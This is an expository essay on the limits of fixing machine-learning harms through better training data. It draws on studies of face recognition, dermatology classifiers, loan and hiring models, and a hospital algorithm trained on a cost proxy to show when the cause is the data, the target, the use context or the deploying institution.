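# The limits of fixing deployment harms by improving training data alone

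## What does it mean to fix a harm by improving training data?

Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a system that recognises faces or judges loan applications, developers collect past cases as training data, and a program adjusts the many numbers in a mathematical function, called a model, until the model's outputs fit those cases well. When such a system harms people after its release, for example by misidentifying a suspect or turning down qualified applicants, a common response is to improve the training data and rebuild the model. People have proposed this remedy for face recognition and for systems in health care, welfare and policing, and it is now a leading way to shape how language models behave.

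Improving training data sometimes fixes a harm. Whether it can in a particular case depends on where the harm comes from, and the data are only one possible source.

### From data to decision

Suppose a bank wants software to help it approve loans. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), MIT computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag follow this example through each stage. The bank first chooses whose records to use, perhaps those of everyone in the state who has applied for a loan before. For each person, it records features such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. The label might be whether the person repaid an earlier loan.

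The label determines the target, which is the quantity that developers train a system to predict or maximise. For a language model, the target is sometimes a reward, a score that training pushes upwards. The bank wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but nobody can observe that directly. Past repayment is a proxy for creditworthiness, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about, just as health spending can stand in for health need.

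With 1,000 records, the team might train on 600, use 100 to choose between candidate models and hold back 300 for a final test. The finished model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. To turn this score into a decision, someone has to pick the score above which the software recommends approval, someone designs the screen that displays it, and a loan officer reads the screen and approves or rejects the application. These people, procedures, thresholds and tools make up the use context. The bank itself chose to lend this way and decides whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

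A harm can therefore come from four places: the training data, the target, the use context, or the institution that runs the system.

### What counts as a data fix

A data fix changes the training data but leaves the target, the use and the deployer unchanged. The most familiar kind is collecting more examples, usually of people or situations that the first collection missed. Developers who can't collect more can rebalance what they have by drawing some examples more often or by reweighting, which makes some examples count more in training than others. Developers can also correct wrong labels, such as a "not smiling" tag on a photograph of a smiling woman, filter out unwanted material, such as abusive text, and add synthetic examples, including text that another model wrote.

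These repairs can also cause harm. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of blocklists, which are used to delete text containing forbidden words. Blocklists remove a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minority groups, including the language LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health. Synthetic data can amplify stereotypes.

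Relabelling is a data fix only when it corrects labels that someone recorded wrongly. Choosing a different label or reward changes the target, even if the work amounts to editing one column of the same spreadsheet. For example, the bank fixes its data when it corrects repaid loans that clerks entered as defaults, but it changes the target when it stops predicting repayment and starts predicting whether borrowers can repay without falling behind on rent. Without this distinction, almost any successful repair could count as "better data", and the claim that data are the problem could never turn out to be false.

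### Two engineers and one remedy

The first version of *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) opens with an invented story. An engineer building a smile detector notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She spends a week collecting pictures of women until she has as many as she has of men, and the detector gets better on women. Her co-worker wants to predict which job candidates are suitable, using data on candidates whom people have rated. His model rarely picks women, so he tries the same fix and adds many more female candidates, but the results don't change.

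She had good labels but too few of them, whereas the people who rated the candidates in his data had marked women down. Each new record had the same bias, so a larger dataset only taught the model the raters' prejudice more exactly. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded label and the true outcome. Enough data would average out random mistakes, as Suresh and Guttag point out, but it does not average out errors that all lean one way.

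They also express this in notation. Let *X* and *Y* be the true features and outcomes in a population. A sampling step *s* selects people from that population, and two measuring steps, *r* and *t*, turn their *X* and *Y* into the recorded versions, *X′* and *Y′*. Training then produces a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*, and a final step *h* combines the output of *f* with other information to reach a decision. Collecting data on more people changes only *s*. The hiring engineer's problem is in *t*, which turns a candidate's real qualification into somebody's rating, and his new candidates all went through the same *t*. Anyone who relies on a bigger or better-balanced sample is assuming, usually without saying so, that *r* and *t* are sound.

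Suresh and Guttag divide the sources of harm into six types by the stage at which they arise. Improving training data addresses some of these much better than others.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Can a data fix reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world accurately, and the world is the problem | Women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018; should an image search for "CEO" match that? | Partly, if developers sample so that the data depart from the world on purpose |
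| Representation bias | Some groups have too few examples | About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China | Yes |
| Measurement bias | Recorded features or labels are poor stand-ins, often worse for some groups than others | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch some communities more closely | Only where someone can correct the record; a better stand-in for the outcome is a new target |
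| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same measurement means different things | Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, differ across ethnic groups and sexes | Mostly no; equal numbers from each group do not cure it |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will meet | Dark-skinned women were 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks | No; better test data expose a failure and leave the model as it was |
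| Deployment bias | People use the output for something other than its purpose | Courts use scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence | No |

The "partly" for historical bias comes from the revised paper. In 2019 the two researchers wrote that gathering more data would probably not help with this bias, but in 2021 they allowed that deliberate over- or under-sampling might. The revision also includes a seventh source, learning bias, which covers modelling choices that widen the gaps between groups. They take this point from the researcher Sara Hooker.

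Neither list includes harms caused by an institution's own policy. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) describe one such harm in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*. In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North American users because its algorithm did not recognise their names as real. A dataset with more Indigenous names might well have prevented many of these cancellations, but it would not have settled who gets to decide what a real name is, or whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all.

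### The perfect-data test

We can tell these cases apart by asking whether the harm would remain if the developers had perfect data but kept the same target, use and deployer.

"Perfect" data has enough examples of everyone the system will be used on, with every feature and label recorded correctly, but the labels still measure the same thing. Perfect data would remove the smile detector's harm, so the fault was in the data. For the hiring model, perfect data would be a complete and accurate record of what the raters said about every candidate, including their prejudice. The harm would remain because it comes from the target, which is the raters' judgments.

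A practical way to tell a data problem from a bad target is to ask whether anyone can check the right answer. A second person can look at the photograph again and see whether the woman was smiling, but nobody can look up a candidate's true suitability. The hiring engineer would have to choose some other measure, such as performance after a year in the job, and train towards that instead. Someone could argue that the engineer was after qualification, so the ratings were just bad records of it and perfect data would have contained the truth, but that reading makes every bad target a data problem by definition.

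The test has limits. Perfect data may well remove only part of the harm. And a harm that perfect data would remove may still be impossible to fix in practice, if nobody can get the data or pay for them.

### The 2020 dispute over a face upscaler

Much of the present argument goes back to a few days on Twitter in June 2020. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian et al., 2020) had presented a program from Duke University that turns a heavily pixelated face into a sharp portrait. The program searches the faces that an existing image generator, StyleGAN, can produce for one that shrinks down to the same pixels, so it does not recover the original face. On June 20 a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man. Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, wrote that the image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI" (Synced, 2020).

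Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered Wyble, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun said that the generator had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred LeCun to a tutorial she had just given. According to Khari Johnson's column in VentureBeat (2020), she argued in the tutorial that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society.

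LeCun answered that he had never written "only". Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2020) reproduces the thread, in which LeCun listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. He still blamed the data in this case and considered them the main source of bias in modern systems generally, because newer systems work from raw pixels rather than from hand-designed features that carry engineers' assumptions. His preferred remedy was to equalise how often each category appears in training. LeCun asked for a "non-emotional" discussion, which many researchers found condescending towards an expert, and Gebru withdrew. LeCun said he was sad that she would not discuss the substance.

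The two were largely answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why one program drew white faces, and Gebru was talking about the harms of AI in general. Suresh and Guttag later criticised the tweet for treating data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced them, though they did not call it false. A letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter that July, *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, described a hypothetical lending system built on purely unbiased data, which comes close to the perfect-data test. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST publicised its own report under the heading "There's More to AI Bias Than Biased Data". But in *Bias in the Machine*, Arriagada-Bruneau (2026) finds that the dominant approaches still treat bias as a separate technical flaw that engineers can remove.

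For the upscaler alone, good evidence supports LeCun up to a point. Menon and colleagues tested whether their search method was failing to find darker faces that the generator could produce, and found little sign of this. The generator was the more likely cause, since 72.6% of its faces were classified as white in an earlier count.

But the method matters too. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran PULSE with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. It turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats, a far greater skew than the one in the data. They explain this using probability. If a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce a given blurred picture, the chance that the animal is a dog is still at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, because dogs are four times as common. A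 program that always picks the likelier animal will therefore draw a dog for every such picture. They propose posterior sampling instead, which draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that some of those pictures come out as cats.

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) came close to running LeCun's experiment in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained PULSE and four other upscalers twice, once on faces that were more than 80% white and once on a set with seven racial groups in roughly equal numbers, and counted how often the sharpened face appeared to belong to a different race from the original. Balanced data cut one method's error rate from 68% to 36%, but PULSE's only from 65% to 59%. Posterior sampling had an error rate of 33% when trained on the mostly white data and 31% when trained on the balanced data. Switching from PULSE to posterior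 sampling therefore reduced errors much more than rebalancing PULSE's data did, though posterior sampling's pictures tended to be blurry. No method passed the statistical tests for fairness, even with balanced data. The balanced set was also about four times as large, so some of the improvement may have come from its size.

When Laszkiewicz and colleagues gave the image upscaler PULSE photos too blurred to show race, the version trained on mostly white faces generated almost only white faces. The version trained on racially balanced data generated no white faces, and nearly all of its faces looked Southeast Asian or Latino. LeCun was right that different data would change the faces, but training on equal numbers of each race did not make the output balanced.

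Part of the problem is that PULSE accepts any realistic face that shrinks to the right pixels, and many different faces shrink to the same pixels. Even a perfect dataset would not restore the detail that blurring destroyed, so a police officer who used the program to identify a blurred suspect could still get a convincing portrait of somebody else.

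## When has better data reduced harm, and how much can it remove?

Rebalancing the data did little for PULSE, but better data have helped much more elsewhere. The best-known improvement was in commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. They published the audit in 2018 as Gender Shades. Some face collections in common use at the time were almost 95% lighter-skinned, so a company that tested only on those could easily miss failures on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru instead assembled portraits of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin.

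All three products were right about lighter-skinned men roughly 99% of the time. But according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*, IBM's software got close to 35% of darker-skinned women wrong, Face++ 34.5% and Microsoft's 20.8%.

The two researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos. By then all three of the original companies had released new versions of their systems.

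| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | – |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | – |

Overall error on the test also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gap without losing overall accuracy.

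Better data probably explain a good part of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data when they announced their new versions. But Microsoft said it had also changed its testing practices, and no company disclosed what was in its new dataset or whether it had also changed its model or training method, so nobody outside the companies can separate these causes. Amazon and Kairos don't help much as a comparison group because nobody had measured their products in 2017.

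Error rates also depend on which answers are counted. IBM published an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer.

### Changing only the images

An experiment on skin disease was cleaner because researchers kept the same model and target and changed only the pictures. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou et al. (2021) collected 440 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. Nearly half showed light skin and nearly half showed dark skin, and the researchers matched the two groups by diagnosis as closely as they could. They then ran three existing cancer classifiers on the photographs.

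They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. One classifier, DeepDerm, had scored 0.88 on its own test images, but on the Stanford photographs it scored 0.61 for light skin and 0.50 for dark skin. At its usual threshold, it detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin.

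The team first tried to repair DeepDerm without any new images. They retrained it with three methods designed to make a model perform about equally well on every group, but none significantly narrowed the gap. The best scored 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues concluded that missing images, rather than the training method, caused the gap. They are probably right, though the test was slightly unfair to the methods because the training images had no skin-tone labels. The team had to group the images by source collection and hope that skin tone differed between collections.

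In the full version of the study, published in 2022, the team then fine-tuned the classifiers, training the finished models a little further on diverse photographs. This closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) replicated the result. It also reports that classifiers do worse when a lesion is nearly the same colour as the skin around it, and that fine-tuning narrowed this gap too. These results are about the strongest evidence available for fixing a harm with better data.

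However, the diseases missing from these datasets may matter more than the missing skin tones. A clinic that treats mostly dark-skinned patients may also see far more eczema and fungal infection than melanoma, while the big public collections consist mainly of cancers and moles. When a classifier fails there, either difference could be the reason. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two. They measured the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each category) of a model trained on 35,346 images, mostly of cancers and other growths. It scored 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on a collection of mostly unfamiliar ones, where guessing would have scored about 0.14. On images with matched diagnoses, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.14, and the lightest group had the worst results.

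These figures have large error margins because each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. The two comparisons also used different tasks. But Rikhye and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024). They adjusted a model to the mix of conditions expected at a new clinic, and it matched dermatologists' accuracy on unseen images. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, also found a skin-tone gap, of 0.07 AUC across the studies it pools.

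Both gaps are problems with the data, so these results don't count against data fixes in general. But a hospital could spend its whole budget on photographing darker skin and fix only the smaller gap. Kunwor and colleagues also found that the value of new examples depends on what a model has already learned. With only ten labelled photographs per category, a model already trained on a broad range of skin conditions scored 0.41 on the unfamiliar diseases. The cancer model scored 0.19 with the same photographs and hardly more with the full training set.

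### Where face recognition stands now

Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person, so progress on one does not necessarily improve the other. Face recognition software compares two photographs and scores how likely they are to show the same person. Its most dangerous error is the false positive, a match between two different people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that resulted from such matches.

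In 2019, after the improvements to the gender classifiers, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST still tracks these differences. Its *FRTE Demographics* table of false positives, last updated in March 2025, compares high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites an example from NIST's 2022 report. A threshold that gave one false match in 25,000 comparisons among Polish men aged 35 to 50 gave about one in 35 among Nigerian women aged 65 and over, roughly 700 times the rate.

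NIST names under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of group differences. It attributes false positives, which happen even with flawless photographs, mainly to faces that look alike. More training images should help a model tell such faces apart, but NIST's tests don't show how much.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports tests of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database, their shared store of custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not among the roughly 180,000 reference photographs, so any match was a mistake. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned at least one false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women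 and 0.4% for Black men.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, and with them the gap in false matches between groups. But the software then began to miss people who were in the database. It missed 2% of Asian people, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people.

Idemia's software, which the Home Office plans to use as the replacement, did better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the software made no errors of either kind on the same photographs, for any group. Gaps between groups reappeared only outside this range. At a very strict threshold, for example, the software found 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

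So a large demographic gap is avoidable, at least with good photographs. The test was fairly easy, though. It used clear pictures of 401 volunteers, and zero errors in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true error rate of almost one in 1,300. Every extra photograph in a database adds another chance of a false match, and Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Police National Database holds more than 19 million. The laboratory also did not compare how the two companies had trained their software, so Idemia's may have done better than Cognitec's because of better data or because of a newer model.

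### Why more examples sometimes stop helping

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts as a way to work out in advance which gaps more data can close.

If we train a hundred models, each on a fresh small sample of the same size from the same population, their predictions for one person will differ because each model has picked up accidents of its own sample. The resulting error is called variance. The majority prediction may also differ from the best prediction anyone could make with the available features, typically because the model is too simple to follow the real pattern. This error is called bias, in a narrower statistical sense than elsewhere in the debate. Even the best prediction will sometimes be wrong, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes. This remaining error is called noise,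 or irreducible error.

For two groups, 0 and 1, with noise *N*, bias *B* and variance *V*, the gap in error is then

|(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|.

Each part of the error needs a different remedy. More examples from a group reduce the variance for that group. A more flexible model reduces bias, which extra examples can't reduce while the model is too simple. Noise falls only if someone collects new kinds of information about each person.

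The bank in the previous section has records of income, occupation and debt history. Recent immigrants may have almost no debt history in the country, so these features would predict repayment less accurately for them than for everyone else. Adding a hundred thousand accurate records of immigrants would not remove this difference. Adding rent payments to the records might help a lot, but that is a bigger change than adding more records, because the bank would also have to collect rent payments from every future applicant. The example also shows that even data that is perfect in the earlier sense would not give perfect predictions.

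Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between two groups, no model can be equally accurate for both unless it gets new information or predicts less accurately than it could for at least one group. Their analysis excludes biased labels, so it assumes that the recorded outcomes are right.

### A worked example

As a training set grows, error usually falls quickly at first and then flattens out. Chen and colleagues describe it with the formula

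error = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of examples, α and β set how fast the error falls, and δ is a floor made up of noise and whatever bias remains. Let α be 1 and β be 0.5, so that error = *n*^(−0.5) + floor. Group A has 10,000 examples and group B has 400. The part that more data can remove is then 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B.

| | A's error | B's error with 400 examples | Gap | B's error with 10,000 examples | Gap |
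|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both floors are 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |
| A's floor is 0.05, B's is 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Collecting 9,600 more examples of group B removes the whole gap if the two groups have equal floors, but only reduces it from 0.11 to 0.07 if B's floor is higher. In the second case, the gap would still be 0.07 if both groups then grew to a million examples each. Collecting more examples of B alone could reduce it only to 0.06.

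The returns also shrink as *n* grows. Since the removable part falls with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many examples. B's first 1,200 extra examples cut its error by 0.025, and the next 8,400 cut it by only 0.015.

A developer could not tell these two cases apart from the starting position alone. In both, B has few examples and a higher error, which suggests that B needs more data. The developer can check by training on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and seeing whether the gap is still shrinking. This gives only a rough answer, because the part of the gap that more data cannot remove is hard to estimate while the removable part is still large.

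### What happened with real datasets

Chen and colleagues tried this on three datasets and got a different result on each. In one, they predicted ratings from the text of book reviews, and the error was higher for books by women (0.358) than for books by men (0.224). Their curves suggested that more reviews of the under-represented gender might remove this gap completely.

The second task was to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model wrongly classed 44.8% of high-earning women as low earners, compared with 38.8% of high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. With unlimited data, an estimated gap of about 4 percentage points would remain. The model also wrongly classed 11.1% of low-earning men and 3.3% of low-earning women as high earners. Unlimited data would not narrow that gap, which was estimated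 to remain at about 8 points.

To find out what information the data lacked, they looked for the groups where the gap was widest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men. "Manager" covers jobs with very different pay, so more detailed job titles might reduce the gap where data on more people could not.

Their third task, predicting which intensive-care patients would die, shows why a model's error for a group shouldn't be judged by the group's share of the data. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. Black and Hispanic patients died at nearly the same rate (10.9% and 10.3%), yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

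Variance can also make a gap look more reliable than it is. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models on different samples from a well-known set of criminal defendants' records to predict who would reoffend. All 100 models gave the same prediction for one defendant but split evenly on another, whose prediction would therefore have depended on which model a court happened to buy. With a more complex kind of model, the predictions for nearly a quarter of the defendants were essentially coin tosses. When Cooper and colleagues took this into account, most of the standard datasets for studying unfairness turned out to be close to fair before anyone had applied a remedy. Their own remedy for variance, which needs no new data, is to combine many models and give no answer where the models' predictions differ too much.

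### Different errors from the same data

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, collects evidence that models trained on the same data often treat the same group differently, which suggests that a group's error doesn't depend only on the data.

One of Hooker's examples is compression. Companies shrink models so that they run on phones or cost less, either by deleting the numbers in the model that contribute least or by storing all of them less precisely. Average accuracy hardly changes, but Hooker and her colleagues found that the lost accuracy comes disproportionately from groups that are rare in the data, because a number that matters only for rare cases seems to contribute little.

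Privacy methods have a similar effect. Differential privacy, which stops a model from revealing anyone's record, limits how far any single example can change the model and adds random noise during training. Rare groups lose more accuracy because they don't have the thousands of other examples that make up for this in common groups. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which Hooker cites, accuracy fell most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Models also learn common patterns before unusual ones, so a developer who stops training early to save money mostly cuts short the learning of rare cases.

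This refutes the idea that a model merely mirrors its data. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's position that data are the main source of bias, because all three effects harm groups that are rare in the data and would probably do less harm if those groups were common. Hooker's account is consistent with this, since it attributes harm to the data and the design together.

Hooker's stronger argument is that rebalancing a dataset is often impractical. Developers have to know beforehand which characteristics matter and then label every example for them. With millions of images that is often impossible, and even the categories for race differ between datasets. Deciding not to compress a diagnostic model is much easier. She also suggests comparing a compressed model with the original and sending the examples on which they differ to human reviewers, which identifies difficult cases without requiring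 anyone to label the whole dataset. Hooker worries too that calling bias a data problem lets model designers treat it as somebody else's job.

### How far theory rules out equal accuracy

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) tries to turn such observations into three theorems, one each about the task, the amount of data and the type of model.

According to the theorem about the task, if group A's error is ε times group B's and ε is at most 1, the average error over everyone must be at least ε times B's floor. In the second case of the worked example, B's floor is 0.12, so equal accuracy (ε = 1) requires an average error of at least 0.12. A's error would have to double from 0.06 without any benefit to B. If A may have half of B's error, the bound drops to 0.06. Clean data cannot lower the bound, because B's floor is already the error of the best possible predictor using those features. Chen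 and colleagues recommend lowering the floor by measuring something new, which the theorem allows.

Than's result about models corresponds to their bias term. If a type of model cannot represent the pattern in some group, it will perform worse on that group no matter how much data it has from that group.

In the remaining theorem, the most ambitious, Than argues that no learning method can guarantee equal treatment from a limited number of examples, even with clean data and a perfectly accurate and fair rule to find. The proof concerns the worst case, so it allows for tasks much harder than any a real developer would meet. The bound is also weaker than Than's claim. It is that a ratio of the two groups' errors is at least 1/4 on average in the worst case, but equal errors can give a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound. The practical worry is reasonable, since small groups are harder to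 learn about from small samples, but Chen and colleagues' learning curves are better evidence for that.

### Harm from collecting the data

To get more examples of a neglected group, developers have to collect data from people. According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* (2022), Google allegedly sent contractors to large American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in return for $5 Starbucks gift cards. The technical reasoning was sound, since Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of news photographs, is 84% white and 78% male, and models do perform better on darker faces when their training data includes more of them.

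IBM responded to Gender Shades in part by building a collection of photographs called Diversity in Faces. The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where users had uploaded them under licences that allowed reuse. Those users could hardly have agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Bagdasaryan and colleagues later used the collection to show that privacy methods harm darker-skinned people.

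Collecting demographic data can also harm the people it describes. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* lists risks that include assigning people the wrong identity and using their information in ways they never expected. The non-profit considers these risks particularly acute for people of colour, women and LGBTQIA+ people, who are often the people a data fix is meant to help.

Developers can ask for consent, at least on a small scale. In its test, the National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 people who had given informed consent, recruited through agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. The other 180,000 or so faces came from the Metropolitan Police's custody records.

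## What happens when a system is trained towards the wrong target?

Adding photographs of darker skin improved the cancer classifiers because each photograph was labelled with a biopsy result, which was what doctors wanted to know. But records can be plentiful, representative and accurate and still measure something other than what people care about. The best-documented example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

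### Accurate predictions of spending

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

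The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme everyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Outsiders can rarely examine the workings of a commercial product, but these researchers had the inputs, the scores, the label and data on the patients' later health.

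Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The cause was the training label, which was each patient's total medical spending. The developers used it as a proxy for health need, and the software predicted it well for both groups, so a check against actual spending would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

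Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to treatment, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust of doctors or discrimination by them. Patients who receive less care cost less, however ill they are. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore tend to rank Black patients below equally ill White patients, and perfect billing records would not change this.

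To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing a healthier White patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what better software would achieve.

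### Changing one column

To get a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three predictors of their own. All three used the same patients, features and method, and only the label differed. The table describes the patients each predictor placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Their share of all spending | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
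| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor was best at finding what it was trained to find, but the differences were modest. The choice of training target had a much larger effect on who would get help. Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in that group.

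The first row also hints at what a data fix might have done. The manufacturer had trained its software on national data, whereas the researchers trained their cost predictor on patients from the hospital where it would be used, as someone who suspected an unrepresentative sample would have asked. Yet Black patients made up only 14.1% of those the local predictor selected, compared with 17.7% for the original software. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, but it gives no sign that better-matched examples would have helped.

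The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, which the paper gives as an 84% reduction. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives it as 86%, which doesn't match the paper's counts.

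Obermeyer and colleagues kept the same examples and changed the target, which removed most of the harm the old target had caused. This evidence is about as clean as that from Daneshjou and colleagues' experiment on skin images, where the harm came from the examples and changing them removed most of it without a new target.

The 84% probably makes the new label look somewhat better than it is, because the test counted chronic conditions and the new label was partly built from them. Chronic conditions also enter the record only once diagnosed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) lists a documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease and warns that a label may record a lack of testing rather than a lack of illness. If Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illnesses will be missing from the records, and the new label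 would still understate their needs, though by less than spending did.

Doctors could look at a patient's records before deciding, but they corrected little of the original bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

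### How more information can make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that adding features to a model can make its predictions worse when there is label bias. Developers often include every feature they have because they expect useful ones to improve the predictions and useless ones to do no harm.

Let *Y* be the true outcome and *Y′* the proxy in the records. One model predicts *Y′* from some features *X*. A fuller model also uses an extra feature *Z*, and its prediction is *Ŷ*. Both are the best possible predictors of the proxy from their features. Adding *Z* then changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

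E[Var(*Y′* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y′* | *X*, *Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)].

A positive result means that *Z* made predictions of *Y* worse. The first two terms sum to the improvement in predictions of the proxy from adding *Z*, which is never negative. The covariance in the last term is positive if, among people with the same *X*, the fuller model tends to give higher predictions to those whose true outcome *Y* is higher. *Z* improves predictions of *Y* only if twice this covariance exceeds the improvement on the proxy. If the covariance is zero or negative, any improvement on the proxy makes predictions of *Y* worse.

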